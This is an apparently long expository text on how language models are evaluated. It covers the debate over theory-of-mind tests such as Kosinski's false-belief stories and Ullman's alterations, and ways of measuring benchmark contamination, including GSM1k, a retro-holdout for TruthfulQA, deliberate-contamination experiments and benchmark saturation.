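Theory of mind is the ability to track what other people know, believe and want. Psychologists test it in children with short stories. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) reported that the best model tested did about as well on such stories as nine-year-olds. This was another ability that seemed to have appeared in large models without anyone designing it.

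The debate that followed was mostly about how to interpret the scores. Critics doubted that a high score on a test designed for children means the same thing for a language model. They pointed to low scores on altered versions of the stories, but those scores turned out to need equally careful interpretation.

### The two classic tasks

Both tasks date from the 1980s. In the unexpected-contents task, a child finds sweets in a crayon box and has to say what another child, who has not looked inside, will think is in it. The right answer is crayons. In the unexpected-transfer task, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it, and the right answer is the basket. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, say children develop the ability these tasks test between the ages of four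 and six.

A child who can't set aside her own knowledge will answer "sweets" and "the box". The tasks are good at detecting that mistake, but they don't detect the opposite mistake of assuming that the character in the story is always wrong.

### Kosinski's 40 stories

Language models have probably read the classic stories many times, a form of contamination. Kosinski therefore had research assistants who did not know his hypothesis write 20 new stories of each type. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, cannot see inside it, and reads the label.

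The model then had to continue three sentences, each in a fresh session. After a sentence in which Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, the November 2022 version of GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. After "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" 99%. The third sentence tested her belief indirectly, saying that Sam is delighted with her find and leaving the model to name what she loves eating. It gave "chocolate" 82%. Each story also had a version with the contents and label swapped, and a model counted as solving a task only if it got all six answers right.

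Kosinski tested nine models on 40 tasks. Those with up to 6.7 billion parameters solved almost none, and the first version of the largest GPT-3 model solved about 30%. The January 2022 version solved 70%, and GPT-3.5 solved 37 tasks, or 93%.

The comparison with nine-year-olds was unstable. A month later, Kosinski's revised version reported a score of 90% for the same model and matched it to seven-year-olds. The first version had taken its children's scores from a single study, in which seven-year-olds scored 70%. The final version used a meta-analysis of 178 studies, in which six-year-olds scored 75%.

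As a control, Kosinski shuffled the words of two stories 10,000 times each and asked the same questions. GPT-3.5 gave the right pattern of answers in about 3% of the shuffled popcorn stories and 11% of the others, while guessing between the two words would give 12.5%, so the model was not just counting words. But shuffling destroys a story's shape along with its meaning, so this control cannot distinguish a model that follows the plot from one that recognises the type of story. The main character held a false belief in all 40 stories and all their reversed versions, so a model could solve every task by answering with the label or the first hiding place, whatever the character had seen.

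### Ullman's eight alterations

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, tested that possibility within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He changed one story of each type so that the usual wrong belief no longer made sense. The first was the story about Sam's popcorn. In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. The table gives the probabilities that GPT-3.5 assigned to the answer that fits the original story but not the altered one. The direct prompt is about what the character believes or thinks, and the second is about what Sam loves eating or where the character will look for the cat.

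| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Direct prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam what is inside, and she believes it | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | first container | 94% | 90% |
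| The cat is on the containers, not in them | basket | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | basket | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat himself | basket | 99% | 54% |

The transparent bag became the best-known example, and it is also the only one where the error disappeared under the second prompt. Under that prompt, "popcorn" got 58% and "chocolate" got 36%. Ullman had first reported an error under both prompts. He later found that his text had a double space before the sentence in which Sam finds the bag, and that the extra space alone put "chocolate" ahead, 53% to 39%.

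The best-known debunking of the claim therefore contained a small measurement artifact of its own. The error supports Ullman in one way, since a reader who follows the story would not change her answer because of a space. But if a space can move an answer by 17 points, a 20-point lead on one wording of one story is weak evidence. The figures above 90% are much less likely to depend on such details.

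Some of the eight alterations are better tests than others. If Sam cannot read and cannot see inside the bag, "chocolate" is wrong, but she has no reason to believe it contains popcorn either, and the model still has to complete the sentence. The story about Mark adds that neither man knows what happened while they were away, which hints that the cat has moved again. The stories in which Sam hears the truth from a friend or packs the bag herself are less ambiguous. Ullman also noticed that the error was strong when Sam read the label at the end of the story, which suggests that GPT-3.5 was partly repeating whatever came last.

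### What the 2024 version changed

Kosinski revised the study on the advice of reviewers, and it appeared in PNAS in October 2024 as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*. Kosinski's preprint of February 2024 describes the new design in full. Each story now came with three true-belief controls, versions changed just enough that the character should hold a correct belief. In the bag story, Sam looks inside before reading the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what is in the bag. In the cat story, John sees the move, or hears about it, or Mark puts the cat back where it was. With the reversed versions, each task had eight stories with two prompts each, and a model had to get all 16 answers right.

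Under these rules, GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%. GPT-4 did better on unexpected contents tasks (90%) than on unexpected transfer tasks (60%).

GPT-3.5 had fallen in two steps, from 90% to 60% when Kosinski corrected the stories, and then to 20% when he added the controls. It is tempting to read the second step as the share of its success that came from assuming that characters are wrong, but the scoring rule makes that reading unsafe. Without the controls, a task took four correct answers, and with them it took 16. If the twelve new answers had been exactly as hard as the first four, and errors had been independent, a score of 60% would have dropped to

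0.6⁴ ≈ 13%

which is lower than the 20% that Kosinski found. Errors probably cluster within a task, so the expected drop is smaller than this. Still, all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the effect of adding questions, just as it exaggerated the jumps in arithmetic. Accuracy on each type of story would be a better guide than the share of perfect sets.

The new scores rule out the simplest explanation, that the model always assumed a false belief. Such a model would have failed every task, but GPT-3.5 solved eight. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation, since random choice between two words would produce 16 correct answers about once in 65,000 attempts.

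The evidence is stronger for GPT-4. It answered correctly in 99.6% of 1,000 runs when Sam's cousin told her about the popcorn, a story very similar to the trusted-friend version that GPT-3.5 had failed. When Sam had looked inside the bag, GPT-4 was right in 88.5% of runs. Its total score had fallen only from 95% to 75%, although the two figures may describe slightly different models, since the first dates from March 2023 and the second is for the June version.

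None of Kosinski's controls used a transparent container. He argues that a model may fail a test with a transparent container simply because it does not understand transparency, much as poor children once failed an intelligence test item because they did not know what a regatta was.

### Valid for children, invalid for models

Kosinski's first preprint ended with two possible explanations for how GPT-3.5 solved the tasks. Something like theory of mind might have emerged in the model. Or the model might have exploited unknown patterns in language, in which case people might do the same, and psychologists would have to re-examine decades of research. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) still introduces the field with this dilemma.

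Ullman answers first that the models did not really pass. He then argues that even if later models did pass, a test could be valid for people but not for machines. He points out that people judge minds by more than answers. They may ignore "have a nice day" from a recording and still think it rude to ignore the same words from a person. Children have also read or heard far less language than a model has, and there are independent reasons to think their minds work differently from models.

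A little probability makes the argument precise. How much a pass says about an ability depends on the ratio

P(pass, with the ability) / P(pass, without it)

Suppose that 90% of children who have theory of mind pass the test and 10% of those without it do. A pass is then nine times as likely from a child who has it. Now suppose that a model with theory of mind would also pass 90% of the time, but a model without it could pass 80% of the time by following the usual plot of such stories. A pass is then only about 1.1 times as likely from a model that has theory of mind, so the same test gives almost no evidence of it.

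That answers the dilemma, but it does not show that any model lacks theory of mind. Someone still has to find another way to pass the tests and show that the model uses it. Ullman declined to publish a systematic set of alterations because developers could train models on it. The worry is reasonable, but if sceptics can attribute every future pass to training, no result could refute them.

The second option was also less drastic than it sounded, because researchers could keep the tests and use true-belief controls. According to the 2024 preprint, psychologists already had these controls because they knew that a child can pass a false-belief task by assuming that the character must be wrong.

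Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement over whether models have theory of mind to two meanings of "having" it. A model might give the same answers as people, or it might reach them the same way. Their example is the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead shows that it recognises itself by touching its own head. A robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot would pass without recognising itself, but this would not make the test less valid for animals.

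They add that most positive findings concern a model's answers and most negative ones concern how it reaches them. That division is a little too neat, because the negative results on altered stories, such as the one with a transparent bag, also concern answers. Kosinski, following Alan Turing, argues that the difference between having theory of mind and behaving as if one had it hardly matters in practice, and capability claims are about behaviour. But a model that agrees with people on the standard stories and disagrees with them on slightly different ones has not matched human behaviour, whatever goes on inside it.

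### How much one failure should count

Ullman expected readers to object that a few failures should not outweigh so many successes. In response, he describes a machine that gets 100 products such as 5 × 5 right but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score would be above 99%, but the failure would suggest that it had memorised the easy answers. Kosinski replied that Ullman had chosen two of Kosinski's 40 tasks, and that a few failures don't prove that a model lacks an ability or show how often it fails.

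The multiplication example works mainly because of the choice of question. If the machine had got 213 × 261 right, that one answer would have been stronger evidence than the other 100, since hardly anyone would expect a memorised list to include the product. An item deserves extra weight when the two explanations predict different answers to it, whatever the result. None of Kosinski's first 40 stories met that condition, so another thousand like them would not have helped decide between the explanations, and Ullman was right not to average the results.

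The example also relies on the assumption that anyone who knows the method gets the right answer, but many people who can do long multiplication would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. One failure is enough to refute the claim that a model tracks beliefs reliably. To show that the model cannot track them at all, a tester would have to ensure that the altered story is no harder in any other way, but altered stories usually require some extra inference.

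Kosinski reasonably asked for a failure rate, and Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) provided one in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* They applied Ullman's types of alteration to Kosinski's stories and added true-belief versions, for a total of 183 questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered 18.8% of the questions correctly on unexpected-contents stories with a transparent container.

A model that was merely confused between the two candidate answers should have been right about half the time, so being wrong four times out of five means that something was biasing the models towards the label. Like the wrong numbers that Pfungst made Clever Hans tap, this result shows that a shortcut was used, not just available, but it does not show why the models followed the label.

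### Seeing and recognising

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) rewrote the transparent-container stories one step at a time, using a method they named SCALPEL. Each edit spells out one inference that a human reader would make without noticing. If the score rises, the model had probably been missing that inference.

They asked the model about each of 14 stories 20 times per edit, with two answers to choose from, so guessing would score 50%. In the example they print, Anna finds a container of ice cream labeled "jam", and the question is what she loves eating. GPT-3.5 had got Ullman's popcorn story right when the question was worded in this indirect way, so its success there may have been specific to that story. They tested the March 2023 chat version of GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which had solved 90% of Kosinski's unexpected-contents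 tasks.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
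| She reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | not tested | 27% |

Explaining what transparency means made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion that the models did not understand the concept. Saying that Anna looks at the container helped, but both models still scored below chance. GPT-4 did well only when the story said that she recognises the contents.

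The last two rows are controls that Pi and colleagues added after seeing the main results. The extra sentence had moved the label further from the question and had also mentioned a mental state, either of which might have raised the score. GPT-4 stayed at 27% when Anna recognised the label instead of the contents, so distance explains little. It reached 56% when she visualised the contents, so merely mentioning a mental act doesn't explain a large part of the gain, though "visualises what is inside" also hints that she knows what is there.

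Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, but failed to infer that someone who looks into a transparent container recognises what it holds. Keller and Eisenmann go further and attribute the errors to a poor model of the physical world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. They suggest that a system that has never seen a transparent bag finds it harder to work out what can be seen through one. The third row of the table counts against that view, because telling GPT-4 that anyone can see inside should have helped if the difficulty had been physical, but it made no difference.

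The missing step was inferring what a person knows from what she looks at, which is a large part of what theory of mind is for, as Pi and colleagues acknowledge. Once the story includes the fact that Anna recognises the contents, her belief is all but stated, and GPT-4 only has to keep the label from overriding it. The experiment therefore narrows down the failure without excusing it. GPT-4 could use a character's knowledge when the story supplied it, but often did not infer that knowledge itself.

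Even with every step spelled out, GPT-3.5 scored 54%, hardly better than chance, so the missing inference doesn't fully explain its failures.

### People fail some of the altered stories too

Calling an alteration trivial implies that people would handle it easily, but for some time nobody had checked whether they did. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave such altered stories to 757 people as well as to the models in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). The GPT models did badly, as before, but the people failed half of the alterations.

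Carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason the online volunteers failed these alterations, because another group that Strachan and colleagues recruited in the same way made almost no mistakes on ordinary false-belief stories. The volunteers may have expected the familiar plot, or not thought about what a transparent box would reveal. Strachan and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart for people or for models. Since people have theory of mind, failing one of these alterations cannot prove that a model lacks it. Models also often failed the other half of the alterations, which people passed, and those failures are much better evidence that models lack theory of mind.

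In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically on false-belief tasks. They argue that wrongly inferring a false belief when the container is transparent would be evidence of such training. But a model could also make this error because it does not connect looking with recognising, which is why GPT-4 failed. People also fail some altered stories without any such training.

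Hu and colleagues argue that altered stories may test general reasoning as well as theory of mind. Ullman, who made the original alterations, is one of the three researchers, so he now accepts that a model can fail the altered versions for more than one reason.

### A false failure and a false success

Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with people on five tests, including false-belief stories. They wrote new items for the tests that were already published, in case the models had memorised the existing ones. People and models all did almost perfectly on false beliefs. GPT-4 beat the human average on irony, on hints and on a set of stories about misdirection and similar behaviour. It did worse than people at recognising a faux pas, while LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, did better than people, but both of these faux pas results turned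 out to be misleading.

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes she will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no, as it is for every story in the test. The GPT models usually replied that the story did not include this information, and they said that the speaker knew in only 2 of 349 responses. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right, so it had been able to draw the inference but had not committed to it.

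LLaMA2-70B had the opposite problem. The right answer was always that the speaker did not know, so a model biased towards that answer would get full marks. Strachan and colleagues wrote new versions in which the remark suggested that the speaker did know, or left this unclear. People and both GPT models changed their answers to match. LLaMA2-70B gave much the same answers in these two versions, so its apparent superiority was probably due to a bias towards the answer that the original test counted as correct.

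In a wider survey, Shapira and colleagues ran 15 models on six kinds of task and found that scores depended heavily on the choice of test. One model got 96% on a set of stories about moving shapes, while on a faux pas test the best model did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer. The format also affected GPT-4's score on a test of social common sense, which was 79% when it chose directly among the answers and 72% when it reasoned step by step first. Models tended to do better on older datasets, possibly because they had seen them in training or because newer ones are harder.

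### Interactive tasks and newer models

In a story, the model is given all the facts and only has to answer a question. In a conversation or a joint task, it must also notice who knows what without being asked, then act on it. Hu and colleagues cite two results from 2023. Kim and colleagues found that models did poorly in conversations where participants had different information, even with extra training or step-by-step reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track what characters believed but struggled to work out what someone should do about it.

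Research on this subject has lagged well behind the models. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) used chains of mental states such as "I think that you believe that she knows". GPT-4 reached the adult level overall and beat adults on chains of six, but it was almost three years old when the article came out in January 2026. The discussion of theory of mind in Keller and Eisenmann's July 2026 review also relies on results from GPT-4 and its contemporaries. The evidence from altered stories and interactive tasks is therefore about models from 2022 to 2024. It doesn't show whether a model from 2025 or 2026 would still say that Sam expects chocolate in a transparent bag.

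There is no good reason to assume that later models would also fail the altered stories. GPT-4 passed a close variant of one of Ullman's alterations within months, and Ullman expected later models to pass both the classic tests and various alterations of them. But a correct answer to the original popcorn story would now be weak evidence of theory of mind, since the story and its solution have been public since 2023. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which companies keep updating their models on new test items, so that the models look more sophisticated while working as they did before. Pang and colleagues conclude that changing the names and objects is not enough, and that the tests need stories built on patterns quite unlike the published ones.

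## Test questions in the training data

False-belief stories became weaker evidence once they and their solutions were public, and the same can happen to any published benchmark. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, where test questions and their answers are easy to find. Finding out whether this contamination explains most of the rise in test scores requires measuring how much it adds to a score, which is harder than showing that it took place.

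### Degrees of contamination

A test question might ask how much money a baker has left after selling 14 loaves at $3 each and spending $12 on flour. In the mildest case, the training data contains this question without its answer, so the wording is familiar but the model still has to calculate the $30. If the training data also contains the answer, the model can repeat it without doing any arithmetic. A close paraphrase, in which a florist sells 14 bunches at $3 each and spends $12 on ribbon, can help almost as much because the numbers and steps are the same. A discussion of the question, such as a forum post about people who forget to subtract the cost of the flour, may reveal the method without quoting the question.

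A model can also score higher legitimately, by learning the subject. A model that has read many explanations of multiplication and subtraction will do better on the baker question and similar questions, and the test is meant to measure this general skill.

Tuning a model to a benchmark's style falls between training on the test questions and improving the model's general ability. GSM8K comes with thousands of practice problems that developers are allowed to train on. These teach a model to expect a short story, a few steps of basic arithmetic and a whole number as the answer. A model trained on them may outscore another that is just as good at mathematics. Its score is a fair predictor of its performance on new questions in the same style, but not on mathematics in general.

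### Four ways to look for it

Anyone who has the training data can search it for test questions, usually by looking for long runs of identical words. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words with a test question. Such a search finds copies but misses paraphrases, which may share no more than two consecutive words with the original. Most companies keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot search it. A confirmed match shows that the question was in the training data but doesn't establish whether it changed the score.

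A tester who can't see the training data can give the model the first part of a test item and check whether it completes the rest word for word. If nobody could have guessed the rest, an exact match is strong evidence that the item was in the training data. Researchers have used this test to question the scores of Qwen models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A failure to complete the item is much weaker evidence that it was absent, because a model can learn an answer without learning the wording of the question. Methods that try to detect contamination from a finished model's behaviour are generally unreliable.

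Another check is to test a model on questions written after its training ended, which it cannot have seen. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, released in January 2025, scored 62.8% on AIME 2024 and 44.4% on AIME 2025, which took place the following month. The drop suggests contamination, but the 2025 exam may have been harder, and with only 30 questions in each exam, an 18-point difference could also be due to chance. Such a comparison needs many more questions and some evidence that the old and new ones are equally difficult.

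The most direct way to measure how contamination affected a score is to write a new test, with questions that match the old ones as closely as possible, and see whether scores fall. This comparison can show an effect whatever form the contamination took. But a drop could also mean that the new questions are harder. A closely matched test also can't reveal tuning to the old test's style, because a model that has practised that style will do better on both.

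### GSM1k, a twin of GSM8K

The best-known twin is GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K that Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Annotators read three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without help from any language model. Other annotators solved each problem independently, and the team discarded problems on which the answers disagreed. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers, which make problems harder for models, so the team also dropped problems until the answers were about the same size as GSM8K's. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained. The annotators' work cost about $180,000.

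Zhang and colleagues then checked how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 other people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. That difference is well within chance, but it gives no sign that GSM1k is harder. The team also tested models whose training data was older than GSM8K. This check was nearly worthless for GPT-2, which solved less than 1% of either set, too few to show which was harder.

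They tested about 60 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The last column of the table shows the drop under a second prompt with different worked examples and a different answer format. A negative drop means the model did better on the new problems.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
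| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on the old and new ones. Even the models whose scores dropped had not simply memorised the answers. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved half of them, though it could not have seen any of them before.

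Whether a model appears to have trained on test questions can depend on the prompt. DeepSeekMath scored 18.7% on GSM8K with one prompt and 76.0% with another, so the low score must have mostly reflected whether it wrote its answers in the expected format. With the first prompt, it seemed to do better on new problems than on GSM8K, but with the second, its score fell on new problems by one of the largest margins of any model.

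The first version of the paper, from May 2024, reported drops of up to 13 points, and Zhang and colleagues' summary on Scale AI's website still gives that figure. The later version, published at NeurIPS, reported a maximum of 8. Between the two versions, the set shrank from 1,250 problems to 1,205, and the team raised the limit on answer length from 256 tokens to 1,000 because the old limit had cut some models off mid-reasoning. The first version reported a drop of almost 10 points for Phi-3, which solved just over 68% of the new problems. In the later version, two editions of Phi-3-mini solved about 75% and dropped by 4 points and 1 point. Some of the original evidence for contamination was therefore probably a measurement artifact too.

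### What a small drop can hide

A strong model has little room to drop. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the old questions and solves all other questions at its true rate, p. It scores m + (1 − m)p on the old test and p on the twin, so

drop = m(1 − p)

GPT-4o solved 92.9% of the new problems, so even memorising all of GSM8K would have produced a drop of only about 7 points. Its measured drop was 0.2 points, with a standard error of about 1 point, so the true drop could be as high as 2.2 points. By the formula, that would mean it had memorised about 30% of the test. Yi-6B-Chat's drop of 8 points corresponds to only 12%, because each memorised answer would raise its score far more on average. GPT-4o's result is therefore good evidence that its score was accurate, but not that its training data was free of test questions.

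Zhang and colleagues think the leading models had probably seen some GSM8K problems but could solve new ones anyway. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and that the company is unlikely to have kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. The inference is reasonable, but under the formula the size of the drop also depends on how many new problems a model can solve. With the same share memorised, a model that solves 85% of new problems would show a drop less than a third as large as one that solves 50%.

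The cause of the drops is less certain than their existence. A model that has memorised a text should give it a high probability, so Zhang and colleagues compared each model's drop with the probability it gave to the GSM8K questions. They found a correlation, but they describe 0.36 as the rank correlation in one place and as its square in another. Their p-value of 0.03 fits the first description much better. If so, the probability measure accounts for about 13% of the variation in the models' ranking, not 36%.

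Some models don't fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22B gave the test questions the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-trained version gave them the highest, yet the two had similar drops. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the questions a fairly low probability. A second model was used to score its reasoning during training, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this model passed on information about GSM8K solutions. Llemma's developers found a few GSM8K problems in its public training data, but its scores barely dropped. Developers can also inflate a score without any leak, for instance by saving many copies of a model during training and releasing the one that does best on the benchmark.

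### A stricter twin, for TruthfulQA

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set a higher standard for a twin test, which they call a retro-holdout. It must be similar enough to the original to pass for a part that the makers had kept secret. The researchers wrote one for part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. They left out the questions that TruthfulQA's makers had chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, since that version of GPT-3 is no longer available to select new ones the same way.

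The new questions had to pass four checks of their similarity to the original TruthfulQA questions. Models released before TruthfulQA had to score about the same on both sets, and the sets had to be close in meaning by a computed measure. A language model trained to tell the sets apart was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People asked to pick the one new question out of three were right 31.3% of the time, slightly below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

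Some of the 20 models tested scored as much as 16 points lower on the new questions. GPT-4 dropped by 11.1 points, although it had done slightly better on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The two results are compatible, partly because GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM1k, so contamination could have added at most 8 points to its GSM8K score. The tests also differ in that a model can solve a word problem it has never seen, but cannot work out whether a popular belief is true if it has never read about it.

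Haimes and colleagues compared these drops with an earlier study's results from a completion test, in which models had to reproduce a missing wrong answer from TruthfulQA. The two measures ranked the three models in opposite order. GPT-3.5 had the largest drop (13.1 points) and the fewest exact completions (10%), while Mistral 7B had the smallest drop (8.5 points) and the most exact completions (15%). Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these figures don't support using completion rates to estimate how inflated a score is.

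The check on difficulty is the weak point. For two of the three older models, the margin of error was more than 7 points, so the new questions could have been several points harder and still passed the check. These models were also much less capable than GPT-4, and Haimes and colleagues had to give them extra help, such as example questions and more than one guess, to get useful scores. Perhaps TruthfulQA already covered the most famous misconceptions, leaving more obscure ones for the twin. A weak model might do equally badly on both, while GPT-4 would have been trained on many corrections of the famous ones. This is speculation, but the four checks do not rule it out.

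Haimes and colleagues conclude that, without oversight, developers "will game evaluations". Their results cannot show this, because accidentally copying a public test from the web into the training data would produce the same drop in scores as training on it deliberately.

### Rewriting the old questions

Writing new matching tests such as GSM1k is expensive, so researchers have tried using software to alter existing questions. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on GSM8K questions with the same stories but different numbers. Logical errors, which the study separates from arithmetic slips, rose by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and by about 1 point for GPT-4o. They fell by 2 points for Phi-3 Mini, even though that model had scored 4 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Changing the numbers may not reveal contamination if a model has memorised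 the steps of a solution. Phi-3 Mini may also have had little contamination, since its drop on GSM1k was less than 1 point with the second prompt.

*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled test of 20 ways of altering questions, including replacing words with synonyms, translating the questions, adding irrelevant text and generating new questions from the old ones. The researchers took ten models that appeared to be uncontaminated, deliberately trained them on five benchmarks, and checked whether altering the questions cancelled the advantage from that training.

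Sun and colleagues judge each method of altering test questions by its fidelity and resistance. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the alteration. Resistance is the share of altered questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the originals. A method needs both, because replacing a mathematics test with a history test would give high resistance but no longer measure mathematics.

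These numbers are better than average scores, which can match by coincidence. Suppose a clean model gets only questions 1 and 2 right out of five on the original test, and a contaminated model gets only 4 and 5 right on the altered test. Both score 40%, but the two tests are not measuring the same thing.

None of the 20 methods had significantly higher resistance on all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged. This criterion is demanding, since a method that worked on four of the benchmarks would still fail it. Even so, the result is a reason not to trust a score just because someone has reworded the test.

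### Adding test questions on purpose

A test and its twin contain different questions, so they may differ in difficulty. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two copies of the same model on the same tests. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 worked solutions. They trained the other on the same kind of data plus half the questions from six mathematics and science tests, with solutions from a stronger model. Each test question appeared three times in the data, and the model went through the data five times.

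The clean copy averaged 38.4% on the six tests, and the contaminated copy averaged 47.2%. If this 8.8-point advantage had come entirely from the half of the questions that the contaminated copy had seen, it would have outscored the clean copy by almost 18 points on that half. On AIME 2025, the clean copy scored 24.8% and the contaminated copy scored 31.6%.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues took models that had already learned to reason step by step and trained them further on test questions alone. The average score of OpenThinker3-7B rose from 42.5% to 47.3%, and its AIME 2025 score from 21.7% to 33.3%. The effect varied widely between models of similar size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained almost 12 points on average, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained less than 3.

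These gains measure more than memorised answers, because the contaminated copy of Qwen2.5 also got 1,866 extra examples of exactly the kind of problem in the tests. A third copy trained on as many similar problems from elsewhere would have shown how much of the gain came from practice. Wang and colleagues found that some contaminated models also became more confident on the half of the questions they had not seen, which suggests that practice played a part. The exposure to test questions was also heavy, and a model trained on a vast collection of web pages in which a test question appears once or twice would probably gain much less.

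Seeing a worked solution to a test question inflated scores far more than being rewarded for the right answer, at least over a short period of training. In another comparison, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on clean solutions, then briefly used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempted problems and got a reward for each right answer. Qwen2.5 averaged 39.7% when this second stage included the test questions and 40.5% when it did not. A Llama model did slightly better with the test questions, at 37.6% against 35.4%.

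### How much of the rise contamination explains

Contamination can inflate the scores of both an old model and a new one without explaining the improvement between them. If it adds 5 points to each score, the improvement is still real. Researchers can check this for GSM8K by comparing how much scores rose on it with how much they rose on GSM1k.

| Older and newer model | Rise on GSM8K | Rise on GSM1k |
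|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | 17.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Phi-1.5 to Phi-3-mini | 46.4 points | 47.4 points |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B | 36.1 points | 33.2 points |

In the Llama pair, contamination might account for 3 points of the 36-point rise. In the other two pairs, it accounts for none of the rise, even though both Phi models scored lower on the new problems. Contamination therefore does not explain most of the improvement for these models on this test. TruthfulQA may be different, since its drops were larger. Neither twin provides evidence about models released after 2024.

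*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the ICML conference, examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer tell the best models apart. If leaked questions were the main cause of saturation, benchmarks with secret questions should take longer to saturate. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference between public and private benchmarks, and they reject the idea that public ones saturate faster.

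Their measure compares the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

saturation = e^(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The result is 1 if the top five models are tied and close to 0 if they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test of n questions had only √n, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the top five models score between 88% and 91% on a test of 1,600 questions. The formula treats it as a test of 40 questions and gives a saturation of 0.83, which is high. Counting all 1,600 would give a figure below 0.001. When they counted every question, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five categories, although the order of the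 benchmarks remained much the same. The count of 29 therefore depends heavily on how the formula counts questions. The study's finding that larger tests are less saturated also follows partly from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower saturation figure.

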